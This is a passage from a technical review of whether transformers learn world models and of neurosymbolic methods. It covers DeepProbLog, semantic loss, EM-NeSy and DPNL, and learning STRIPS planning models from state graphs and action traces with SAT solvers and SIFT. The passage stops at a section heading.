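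In the best-known early study, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. It nearly always predicted legal moves, and probes could read the contents of the board from its internal vectors. When the researchers edited those vectors, its predicted moves changed to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe does better if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. In 2024 Adam Karvonen reported similar results for a transformer trained on chess games.

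Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubt that making legal moves is strong evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers propose stricter tests based on a theorem about formal languages: two states differ exactly when some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. A network passes the compression test if it accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state, and the distinction test if it accepts different continuations after routes to different states.

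The researchers applied the tests to taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers to predict the turns of each ride from its start and destination. Separate networks learned from shortest routes, shortest routes with some noise in the distances, and random walks.

| Training rides | Likeliest next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Valid routes | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
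|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time for pairs of places it had never seen together. But its performance collapsed when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal one. The network trained on random rides performed much better with these detours, but the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They judged it "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

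A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a trained network brings to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further, on a small sample, to output the force on each planet, but its results were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to the network's output for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), whereas Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses and positions as input.

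Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether each network gave the same label to two games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had first learned from 20 million games scored 0.70, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71. Some other architectures gained from the earlier training. The networks that had it tended to treat boards alike if they allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

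Two replies appeared in 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the network's trouble with planetary orbits to the input format. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered position from those vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the problem and added noise during training so that errors didn't accumulate. The network's vectors then encoded the shape of each orbit almost exactly (R² of 0.998), much as Kepler described planets by their ellipses. To make the vectors encode force as precisely (R² of 0.999, against about 0.9 before), they had to restrict the network to the last two positions.

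This fits Goyal and Bengio's view that scale is not enough without suitable biases. But the limit of two positions was chosen by people who already knew that Newton's equation needs no more. The ellipse-fitting networks also made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not have favoured the physical law. The evidence that the network represents force comes from a probe, which is weaker than showing that the network uses force on a new task. Vafa's test may have the opposite weakness, since further training can alter what a network has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

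The other reply, by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi network trained on random rides. They averaged the network's vectors over all the times the taxi stood at a given intersection to get one direction per intersection. These directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the network used them, they changed the taxi's position in the vector only, by subtracting the direction for one intersection and adding the direction for another next to the destination. The network then chose the right turn from the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with a random intersection. When they inserted an intersection and a turn, the correct next intersection had the largest response for 77% of streets and ranked in the top five for 93%.

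So the network contained a good map, and the failures came from errors in tracking the current position on it. More than 4,500 directions crowd into a small part of the vector space, with an average angle of only 48° between nearest neighbours. This is the overlap that Shi and colleagues describe. On a long ride with the goal still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test data. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but compression improved only from 0.52 to 0.69.

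They also explain the lumping that Vafa's team found. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so mistaking one for another often does no immediate harm. However, by the same measure, the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes could distinguish only 13% and 17% of intersections, so Vafa's verdict holds up for those two. Whether a network has a bad map or has a good map but tracks its position unreliably may not matter much to a user, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to repair the network. A STRIPS state has no comparable weakness, because its update rule is as exact at the ninetieth step as at the first.

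### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Networks may also develop something like variables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how the open model Llama3-70B works out an abstract rule from examples. Suppose the model has to continue the text "dax fep dax, wug lum wug, zib tov". The words are meaningless, so it can't rely on their associations. It has to pick up the pattern A B A and answer "zib".

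Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that together do this. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" convert each word into a variable based on its relation to the other words, so that the last word of each example becomes an A. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern of variables by predicting another A. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word A stands for in the current example. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also develop symbol abstraction heads. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on the vast range of text that a large model is trained on.

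Yang and colleagues suggest that this could help resolve the long dispute between symbolic and neural approaches, because reasoning in networks seems to depend on emergent symbolic mechanisms. It fits the 1986 view that distributed codes implement symbolic schemes. Still, a rule like A B A is very simple and has nothing like the add and delete lists that make a schema useful for planning. Even after finding such heads, we don't know on which problems they will work.

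### Objections, and the reply from perception

The main objection to this position is that nobody can say in advance when a network's representation will generalize. The studies above suggest that varied data help. Random rides gave a better map than shortest ones, and for Othello a network trained on synthetic games passed Vafa's 2024 tests while one trained on championship games failed them. But this rule of thumb doesn't predict where a given network will fail. The tests also all use a world of fixed size, with the same streets or the same 64 squares, so none of them shows structural generalization, which a correct `pick` schema provides for any number of packages.

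The other objection is opacity. Beckmann and colleagues could find the map because they had a map of Manhattan to compare it with. Liu and colleagues concede that their probes also required knowing what to look for, and that finding force encoded in a network's vectors does not yield Newton's equations. These methods are much harder to apply in domains where the rules are unknown, which is where a learned model would be most valuable. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, add that the states found in earlier transformers were not good enough for planning, though their own transformers, trained on action sequences, did yield usable STRIPS models.

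Supporters of learned vectors reply that formal languages leave out most of what intelligence needs. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, point out that people are far better than machines at perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language and acting sensibly in context, though they are neither quicker nor more precise. Goyal and Bengio think that much of what people know is hard to put into words, and that words are mostly pointers to this unspoken knowledge. A person can name position and velocity and still be unable to explain how to catch a ball. Distributed representations also help with McCarthy's problem of birds that can't fly. Hinton and colleagues note that a network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it fits, so nobody needs to list the exceptions.

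The case for letting representations form inside neural networks is strongest for perception. Using the atom `at(package1, cell3)` requires something to recognize a package and decide which cell it is in, and no one has written schemas that do this from a camera image. The case is weaker for planning, where a short exact rule often exists and small errors add up. If a network gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 90-step route without a mistake only about 40% of the time.

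## The case for combining them, and how a network is trained through logical rules

Neurosymbolic AI tries to combine the two approaches because each is strong where the other is weak. The basic idea is to have a network process raw, noisy input while a symbolic system does the exact reasoning and stores knowledge that other tasks can reuse.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, Luís Lamb and Frank van Harmelen have long advocated combining the two approaches. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), they and 14 co-authors again argue that rules give guarantees that statistical learning lacks, that people can inspect and change rules, and that a learner that already has some knowledge needs less data. The article defines neurosymbolic AI broadly, including AlphaProof (a Google DeepMind system in which a network proposes proof steps and a proof checker verifies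 them) and networks that respect known laws of physics. Under such a broad definition, the general argument is easy to accept, since hardly anyone objects to a proof checker. Chiatti and colleagues also concede that companies already surround their networks with hand-written code and ship products without a formal method for joining the two. A more specific claim is that logical rules can help to train the network.

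### What is given and what is learned

Proposals differ in what a person supplies and what the system has to learn. For Delivery, the options would look like this:

| Given | Learned |
|---|---|
| The schemas for `move`, `pick` and `drop` | A network that turns camera images into atoms such as `at(package1, cell3)` |
| A network, trained elsewhere, that outputs atoms | The schemas |
| Only images and a record of what happened | Both the network and the schemas |

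In the most common arrangement, people supply the rules and the network learns to interpret the images. This suits tasks such as arithmetic or Sudoku, where the rules are well known and labelling every image would be tedious.

Rule learning has long usually worked the opposite way, starting from the output of perception. *XLOG* (2026), which describes an engine for learning rules from surveillance video, objects that rule learning then has to accept any errors perception makes. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a pretrained model that handles both images and text proposes logical rules from a few labelled pictures of Sudoku grids, a second component tests them, and the model revises them. The system recovered valid Sudoku constraints for three different sets of handwritten characters. However, the model's training text probably included the rules of Sudoku, so this is weak evidence that it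 can discover unfamiliar rules.

XLOG learns its rules and a small neural network at the same time. The rules for events in the video use a predicate for two people being close to each other, which the network computes from their coordinates. The network learns only from how well the rules that use it explain the labelled events, without being given a distance threshold or an example of "close".

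### Training a network through a rule

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced what became the standard example. The learner receives pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used image collection, and for each pair it gets only the sum. A person supplies the rule

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2`

which means that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows N1, Y shows N2, and Z is their sum. The learner has to find out what `digit` means. In DeepProbLog, `digit` is a neural predicate: a network looks at an image and outputs a probability for each digit, and the logic program uses these numbers as the probabilities of the corresponding atoms.

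To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only the digits 0 and 1 occur. The network gives image 1 a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.2 of being 1. For image 2 the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. There are four possible readings:

| Image 1 | Image 2 | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 2 |

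If the label is 1, the program adds the probabilities of the readings that sum to 1: P(sum = 1) = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. It would be 0 if the network put all its probability on those readings.

Training now has to increase P = p₀q₁ + p₁q₀, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that image 1 is 0 or 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the same for image 2. The derivative of P with respect to p₀ is q₁ = 0.7, and with respect to p₁ it is q₀ = 0.3. Dividing by −0.62 gives the derivatives of the loss, −1.13 and −0.48. The rest is ordinary backpropagation, which uses these two numbers to compute the gradients for the network's weights.

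Both derivatives are negative, but p₀ and p₁ must add up to 1, so they can't both rise. The network computes them by applying a softmax to two scores, one for each digit. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for 0 is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1.13 + 0.48) = −0.10, and for the score for 1 it is +0.10. A gradient step therefore makes the network more confident that image 1 is a 0. The same calculation for image 2 gives a derivative of −0.20 for the score for 1, so the network also becomes more confident that image 2 is a 1.

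The rule does not always provide a training signal. If every probability starts at 0.5, the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely, so the derivatives cancel for a pair labelled 1. Pairs with a sum of 0 or 2 have only one possible reading, so they break the tie. If the training data contained only pairs with a sum of 1, a network that read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would have zero loss. This is a simple example of a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives correct answers using symbols that stand for the wrong things.

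Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that received both images together and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog was more accurate and learned faster. They then trained it on one-digit numbers and tested it on three-digit numbers, which required only a small change to the program. Accuracy fell somewhat, because there were more images to misread. The ordinary network couldn't generalize to longer numbers at all. DeepProbLog could because of the rule, as Geffner's argument predicts, and its network only had to read one digit at a time.

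A person can also leave gaps in the program for networks to fill. In one test, Manhaeve and colleagues supplied a sorting program without the step that decides whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. The system learned this decision from lists of two to six numbers, and then sorted lists of 64 numbers without a mistake. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system for filling such gaps, sorted only 21% of the 64-number lists correctly after training on lists of four.

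### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, reached much the same formula from a different problem. They wanted a network's outputs to satisfy a logical constraint, for example that a robot is in exactly one cell. For a constraint α and output probabilities p, the semantic loss is

L(α, p) = −ln Σ_{x ⊨ α} Π_{i: xᵢ = 1} pᵢ Π_{i: xᵢ = 0} (1 − pᵢ).

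The sum runs over every true-or-false assignment x that satisfies α. Suppose there are three cells and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we draw each output independently, exactly one is true with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the loss is 0.54. The calculation doesn't use the robot's true position, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images.

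Xu and colleagues proved that this is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. One is that making a constraint stricter never lowers the loss, so two ways of writing the same constraint always give the same loss. Methods based on fuzzy logic, which replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations, lack this property. When Xu and colleagues wrote the exactly-one constraint in one reasonable way, the fuzzy version had the same value whatever the network's output, so it was useless for training.

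With only 100 labelled MNIST images, the semantic loss raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the labels, it made no real difference, because the network already satisfied the constraint. It helped more on a task with a complicated output, finding the shortest path through a 4 by 4 grid with some connections missing. The share of outputs that formed a path between the right cells rose from 7% to 70%, and the share that were completely correct rose from 6% to 29%. The remaining 30% of outputs still did not form such a path. A planner that applies STRIPS schemas cannot make this kind of mistake, but a network trained with the loss can, because the loss discourages violations during training without preventing them afterwards.

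### Why exact inference becomes expensive

Both methods add up the probabilities of all assignments that fit the rules, a sum called a weighted model count. Two N-digit numbers have 10²ᴺ possible readings, and a 9 by 9 Sudoku grid with ten possible digits per cell has 10⁸¹. Computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

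DeepProbLog and the semantic loss reduce the work by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit and its derivatives takes time proportional to its size, and different images can use the same circuit. But *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that the circuit can grow exponentially with the formula in the worst case. It argues that neurosymbolic methods can still scale, citing approximate training on protein-design data with several thousand interacting amino acids, but acknowledges that approximations can reduce accuracy or remove guarantees.

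The amount of computation depends on the structure of the problem. In adding two numbers, each column of digits affects the next only through a carry of 0 or 1, so a program can work through the columns one at a time, keeping only the probability of each carry. The work grows in proportion to the number of columns. Sudoku has no such order, because every cell constrains others in its row, column and block.

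### EM-NeSy: training on the likely symbols

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) trains the network without differentiating through the logic. It uses expectation maximization, a statistical method from 1977 for learning with hidden variables. It first uses the rules to compute how likely each reading is, given the label. The network then trains on these probabilities as though they were ordinary labels.

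In the example, a sum of 1 leaves two possible readings. The pair (0, 1) has a probability of 0.56/0.62 = 0.90, and (1, 0) has 0.06/0.62 = 0.10. The target for "image 1 is 0" is therefore 0.90, while the network's output was 0.80. In ordinary training with a softmax, the derivative with respect to a score is the network's probability minus the target. Here it is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, the same as before. Seibt and colleagues proved that the two methods always give the same gradient if the probabilities of the readings are exact. The practical advantage is that any program that can estimate those probabilities can be used, including one without usable derivatives.

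They tested the method on adding long numbers, using the column-by-column calculation in both cases:

| Digits per number | Accuracy, EM-NeSy | Accuracy, differentiating through the logic | Training time, EM-NeSy | Training time, differentiating through the logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 1.3 min | 2.2 min |
| 15 | 74.9% | 72.8% | 2.0 min | 7.9 min |
| 100 | 9.2% | 11.6% | 8.5 min | 36.3 min |

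At 100 digits, peak memory use also fell from 91 to 36 gigabytes. The networks had learned to read digits very well from sums alone, and the low accuracy in the last row is about what a good digit reader would achieve. A sum is almost never right unless the network has read every image correctly. A network that reads each image correctly 99% of the time would get 92% of the four-digit sums right (8 images), 74% of the 15-digit sums (30 images) and 13% of the 100-digit sums (200 images).

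The results were much worse with poor estimates. One version kept only the most likely reading and treated it as certain. It averaged 33% on four-digit numbers, and results varied enormously between runs, presumably because training reinforced early wrong guesses. On 9 by 9 Sudoku, where the task is to decide whether a grid is valid, a sampling method reached 53%, barely better than chance.

### DPNL: searching only where the answer is open

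*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the sum itself. Its program fixes one symbol at a time and, after each step, calls a component named an oracle to check whether the remaining symbols can still change the outcome. The oracle returns one of three answers: every completion gives the right label, none does, or the result is not yet known. The program searches further only in the last case.

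Two two-digit numbers have 10,000 possible readings. If they must add up to 63, an oracle that starts with the last digits can reject 90 of their 100 combinations at once, because the sum would not end in 3. Each of the other ten leaves 100 combinations of first digits, so the search needs about 1,100 checks. The number of checks still grows roughly tenfold with each extra digit per number, compared with a hundredfold for the full list. In the experiments, the time per example rose 16-fold from two to three digits and 13-fold from three to four.

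The search can also stop early and return lower and upper limits on the true probability. In the example with the digits 0 and 1, suppose the program has covered only the case where image 1 is 0. It has found outcomes with a total probability of 0.56 that fit the label and 0.24 that don't, leaving 0.20 unexplored. The true probability must therefore lie between 0.56 and 0.76, and it is 0.62. Other approximate methods, such as keeping only the few most likely proofs, don't provide such limits.

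For two-digit numbers, DPNL and DeepProbLog both reached 91% accuracy, but DPNL took 0.03 seconds of reasoning per example and DeepProbLog took 0.48. DeepProbLog did not finish within the time limit on three-digit numbers. Exact DPNL reached 83% accuracy on four digits at 6.1 seconds per example, and early stopping cut the time to 0.27 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. At eight digits, only the early-stopping version of DPNL finished, and its accuracy averaged 72% but varied widely. A-NeSI, which trains a second network to imitate the logical inference, reached 70% at eight digits and was more than 50 times faster. On 9 by 9 Sudoku, DPNL with early stopping reached 76% and A-NeSI 72% when both started from a network that could already read digits.

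Comparisons between these papers need care. A-NeSI scored between 59% and 66% on four-digit numbers in the experiments by Valentin and colleagues, but 93% in those by Seibt and colleagues. Valentin and colleagues explain that they trained all systems only briefly, and that A-NeSI does better with longer training.

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) examines which approximations lose the least accuracy. It reports estimates that are orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods on six tasks, including Sudoku and arithmetic. The better estimates improved learning mainly on tasks whose rules interact closely, because cruder methods ignore those interactions.

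### When a label has many explanations

Even with faster inference, labels become less informative as the number of possible readings grows. A sum of 8 fits nine pairs of digits, from (0, 8) to (8, 0). *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rule out some readings by comparing the vectors a network produces for different images. Suppose the first image in a pair labelled 8 has nearly the same vector as the first image in a pair labelled 2. The two images probably show the same digit, which can only be 0, 1 or 2 because the second pair sums to 2. If so, only three of the nine readings remain for the first pair.

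Applying this everywhere might eliminate every reading of some pair if a similarity is misleading. Naik and colleagues therefore use an optimization program that discards as many readings as possible while leaving at least one for each training example. Adding this step to three existing systems improved their accuracy by up to 48%, 53% and 8%. Besides perception, the distributed code here contributes similarities, which provide evidence that the rule does not.

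### Geffner's division of labour

All the methods trained on sums or Sudoku grids depend on a person who knows the rules. Geffner describes neurosymbolic methods as using prior symbolic knowledge, whereas in his own approach he supplies only the language in which the learner must write its rules.

He also gives the network a different role from the one it has in DeepProbLog, where the logic program cannot read an image without it. In his view, the formal language specifies what the system should learn, and deep learning is one way of learning it. He treats the search for schemas and policies as a combinatorial problem that a solver can handle without a network. He says researchers could use deep learning instead, and hopes that a network could do the search at larger scale.

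Learning the rules with a network is harder than learning perception through given rules, partly because rules are discrete. The `pick` schema either requires `handempty` or it doesn't, but gradient descent needs values it can change gradually. The usual remedy gives each possible requirement a strength between 0 and 1 and rounds it at the end. But a requirement with strength 0.6 has no meaning in STRIPS, and a model that fits the data before rounding may not fit it afterwards.

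There are also many equally good solutions. When the rule of addition is fixed, it ties the symbols to the images, because only 0 + 0 gives 0. If the system has to learn the rule as well, it can swap the two symbols and adjust the rule to match. Correct solutions can even differ in how many predicates they use. Geffner describes a program that learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs, from one small example. It used a single predicate p. For two different objects, p(x, y) meant that y was on x, while p(x, x) meant that nothing was on x. A person would probably have used two predicates, but the learned schema is correct for any number of disks and pegs. A solver can return any of the correct solutions, but a gradient method can get stuck between them, as the undecided digit reader did with a sum of 1. Networks have nonetheless recovered correct action schemas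 in some planning domains.

### Learning rules and perception together by evolution

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) learn the rules without gradients. Each example is a row of eight handwritten digits, and each digit shows whether a particular atom is true (1) or false (2). A list of rules assigns the label, but the system is given only the images and labels. One rule may conclude h if the first three atoms are all false, and a later rule may conclude the opposite if the fourth is also true. Later rules override earlier ones, which makes it easy to express exceptions such as McCarthy's penguins.

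It starts with no rules and a randomly initialized network, then repeats the following steps:

1. It makes copies of the current system. Some keep the rules unchanged, some gain a random new rule, and some gain a simpler version of the latest rule. Each variant comes once with the trained network and once with a fresh one.
2. It trains the network in every copy for five passes through 20,000 examples. For each label, the copy's rules determine which combinations of atoms would explain it, and the semantic loss moves the network towards them.
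3. It compares the copies with their parent on separate data and usually picks one that improved.

Thoma and colleagues ran this 150 times, on 30 hidden rule lists with five data sets each. The median final accuracy was about 99%. The main difficulty was that a bad rule and a bad network could support each other. If the system adopted a rule such as "if atoms 1 and 2 are true, conclude h", the network sometimes learned to read every image as a 1. The rule then fired on every example and was right whenever the label was h, which was enough to beat the other copies. One run got stuck this way in generation 3, escaped in generation 21 and passed 99% in generation 74.

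An ordinary network trained directly on the labels had a median accuracy above 98% with much less computation, but the evolutionary system also produces a list of rules that a person can read and check. Eight true-or-false atoms allow only 256 different inputs, apart from differences in handwriting, so 20,000 examples cover nearly all of them many times. The rules contain no variables, and no rule uses another rule's conclusion. The experiment shows that a system can learn rules and perception together from scratch, but only for a fixed number of atoms, and it doesn't test structural generalization.

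## Can predicates and action rules be learned from data alone?

Thoma and colleagues' evolutionary system learned its rules from scratch, but people had decided that every example contained eight atoms. A planning domain needs predicates that apply to any number of objects, and critics of symbolic learning hold that only people can supply them. Most research on learning action models doesn't test this, because the learner is given the predicates and only has to work out how actions change them. Geffner agrees that finding the variables that make up a state is a key obstacle, but he considers it a technical problem that can be solved.

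Researchers can test this by generating data from a hand-written domain, hiding its predicates and schemas, and checking whether a program recovers an equivalent domain.

### Working backwards from a graph of states

A domain and an instance together determine a state graph, which has one node for every state the agent can reach and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) poses the inverse problem of finding, from given graphs G₁, …, G_k, the simplest domain D and instances Pᵢ = ⟨D, Iᵢ⟩ whose state graphs match them node for node and arrow for arrow. The nodes carry no information about their states, and each arrow is labeled only with the name of an action type, such as "pick", without any objects.

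The Tower of Hanoi shows how little the learner is given. In this puzzle, a disk may never go on top of a smaller one. With three disks and three pegs there are 27 states, because each disk can be on any peg and the rule then fixes the order. The three states with all disks on one peg allow two moves each and the other 24 allow three, which makes 78 arrows, all with the same label. From these 27 dots and 78 arrows, the learner has to invent the objects, the predicates, the action schema and the list of atoms that are true at each dot.

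Bonet and Geffner turned this into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a large formula true. Very efficient programs, known as SAT solvers, exist for such problems. Some of the variables describe the domain ("schema 1 requires atom 2") and others the instance ("atom 5 is true at dot 14"). The formula requires three main things:

- For every arrow, the schema's requirements hold at the start and its effects hold at the end, and no other atom changes.
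- Any two dots differ in at least one atom.
- If a schema is applicable at a dot with certain objects, then an arrow for that action leaves the dot.

Without the third condition, a schema with too few requirements could fit every arrow and also allow moves that the graph doesn't contain.

Each formula fixes the number of schemas, predicates and objects, and how many arguments each schema and predicate takes, so the researchers needed a separate formula for every combination. They allowed at most five predicates, each with up to two arguments, and schemas with up to three arguments. This gave 6,390 combinations for the Tower of Hanoi, and they tried a random tenth of them. The solver proved that 614 of these 639 formulas had no solution, ran out of time or memory on 24, and solved one, which had about 860,000 variables, in 28 minutes.

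In that solution, a schema moves disk d from x to y if d is on x, nothing is on d or y, and both x and y are bigger than d. Afterwards d is on y and x is clear. A peg behaves like a very large disk. Bonet and Geffner chose the names "clear" and "bigger" after working out what the solver's numbered predicates did. The solver had also used "not on" in place of "on" and added some redundant requirements. The schema passed tests on the graphs for four disks and for four pegs, and Bonet and Geffner state that it works for any number of either.

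The variables in the schema were essential to this result. Bonet and Geffner had first tried to describe each state with as few plain true-or-false variables as possible. Five are enough to give 27 states different codes, and a solver that minimizes their number will find such codes. But the individual true-or-false variables then have nothing to do with particular disks, so the code is useless for a puzzle with four disks. When the learner has to explain all 78 arrows with one schema, it does better to describe the state in terms of disks and what they are on.

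A domain that fits its training graph can still fail on other graphs. For a robot moving on a 4 by 3 grid, with separate labels for up, down, left and right, the solver found 229 solutions. Only 78 passed the tests on other grids, 141 failed, and the tests for the remaining ten didn't finish.

Bonet and Geffner had limited the size of solutions but not ranked them. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States*, therefore defined "simplest" exactly. Their program minimizes, in order of priority, the total number of arguments of the action schemas, of the predicates that actions change, and of the predicates that never change, and finally the largest number of atoms true in any state. It uses a different kind of solver, which needs at most ten runs per graph instead of thousands.

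It found correct models in four of five domains. It failed in the fifth, a version of Blocksworld in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. On the graph for three blocks, which has 22 states, the solver found a model and proved that no simpler one fits, but this model was wrong for larger instances. On the graph for four blocks, which has 125 states, the solver found no model in two hours.

The program also worked with some of the data missing. When Rodriguez and colleagues gave it only the part of the Tower of Hanoi graph that a random walk had covered, it found a correct model in all ten runs with 60% of the arrows and in six of the ten with 40%. With 20%, it always returned a model that was too simple.

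The main weakness of this approach is scale. The formula needs a variable for every atom in every state, so the methods handle graphs of at most a few hundred states. Delivery with two packages on a 4 by 4 grid has 4,608 states.

### SIFT: a predicate is whatever a set of actions changes

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, avoid the state graph altogether. Their algorithm, SIFT, learns from traces, which are logs of actions that an agent carried out one after another. Each entry names the action and its objects, and the log contains nothing about the states in between. For Delivery, a short trace is

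`pick(o1, c)`, `move(c, c′)`, `drop(o1, c′)`, `pick(o1, c′)`.

The LOCM systems of Cresswell and colleagues had used the same input since the early 2010s. They look at consecutive actions that involve the same object. They are fast, but nobody knows exactly when they give the right answer. Gösgens and colleagues give a small example that LOCM gets wrong. In effect, a worker makes one item at a time, puts it into box 1 or box 2 if that box is empty, and ships both boxes once both are full. LOCM learns a predicate for only one of the boxes, because one is enough to explain why two shipments never follow each other directly, so its model would let the worker ship with the other box empty.

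SIFT starts from a different way of writing down effects. A schema lists the atoms that an action changes, but we can also list, for each predicate, the actions that change it. In Delivery, `hold(o)` changes when the robot picks up or drops o, and at no other time. Gösgens and colleagues write this as {pick[1], drop[1]}, where the number says which argument of the action is the object in question. They call pick[1] an action pattern. The other predicates become:

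| Predicate | Action patterns that change it |
|---|---|
| `hold(o)` | pick[1], drop[1] |
| `at(o, x)` | pick[1,2], drop[1,2] |
| `robot-at(x)` | move[1], move[2] |
| `handempty` | pick[ ], drop[ ] |

SIFT reverses this. It treats every set of patterns of the same length as a candidate predicate and checks each candidate against the traces. The number of candidates is finite because each action has only a few arguments. To reduce it further, SIFT infers types from the traces. If the same object appears in two argument positions, those positions have the same type, so SIFT never considers a predicate that mixes packages with cells in one position. In Gripper, a domain in which a robot with several grippers carries balls between rooms, inferring types and fixing their order reduces the number of two-argument candidates from 16,383 to 12. With the same method, the single-robot version of Delivery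 has only 31 candidates in all.

The check assumes that actions in the domain never add an atom that is already true or delete one that is already false. So if two actions in a trace change the same atom, and no action between them does, one must add it and the other must delete it. SIFT gives each pattern a sign, plus for adding and minus for deleting, and keeps the candidate if some choice of signs fits all the traces.

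| Candidate | Changes in the example trace | What the signs must satisfy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {pick[1], drop[1]} | o1: pick, drop, pick | pick ≠ drop | passes |
| {pick[1]} | o1: pick, pick | pick ≠ pick | fails |
| {pick[1,2], drop[1,2]} | (o1, c): pick; (o1, c′): drop, pick | pick ≠ drop | passes |
| {drop[1]} | o1: drop | nothing yet | passes for now |

The candidate {pick[1], drop[1]} passes with plus for pick and minus for drop, which makes it `hold`. The opposite signs also work and make it "not held". The candidate {pick[1]} would be a property of packages that only picking up can change. The trace has two pick-ups of o1 with no other change to this property between them, so pick[1] would have to be both plus and minus, which rules the candidate out. The candidate {drop[1]} is also wrong, but o1 is dropped only once in the trace, so SIFT needs a longer trace to eliminate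 it.

To choose the signs, SIFT gives one pattern a plus, gives every pattern that must differ from it a minus, and continues this way until it has covered all the patterns or found a contradiction. This takes time proportional to the number of patterns.

The signs determine the states. If move[1] has a minus sign and move[2] a plus sign, `move(c, c′)` makes `robot-at(c)` false and `robot-at(c′)` true. So `robot-at(c)` must have been true from the start of the trace until the move, including when the robot picked up o1 in cell c. After the move, `robot-at(c′)` is still true at the second pick-up. In both cases, `robot-at(x)` was true just before `pick(o, x)`. SIFT makes every condition that held each time an action occurred a requirement of that action.

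### What SIFT guarantees, and where it failed

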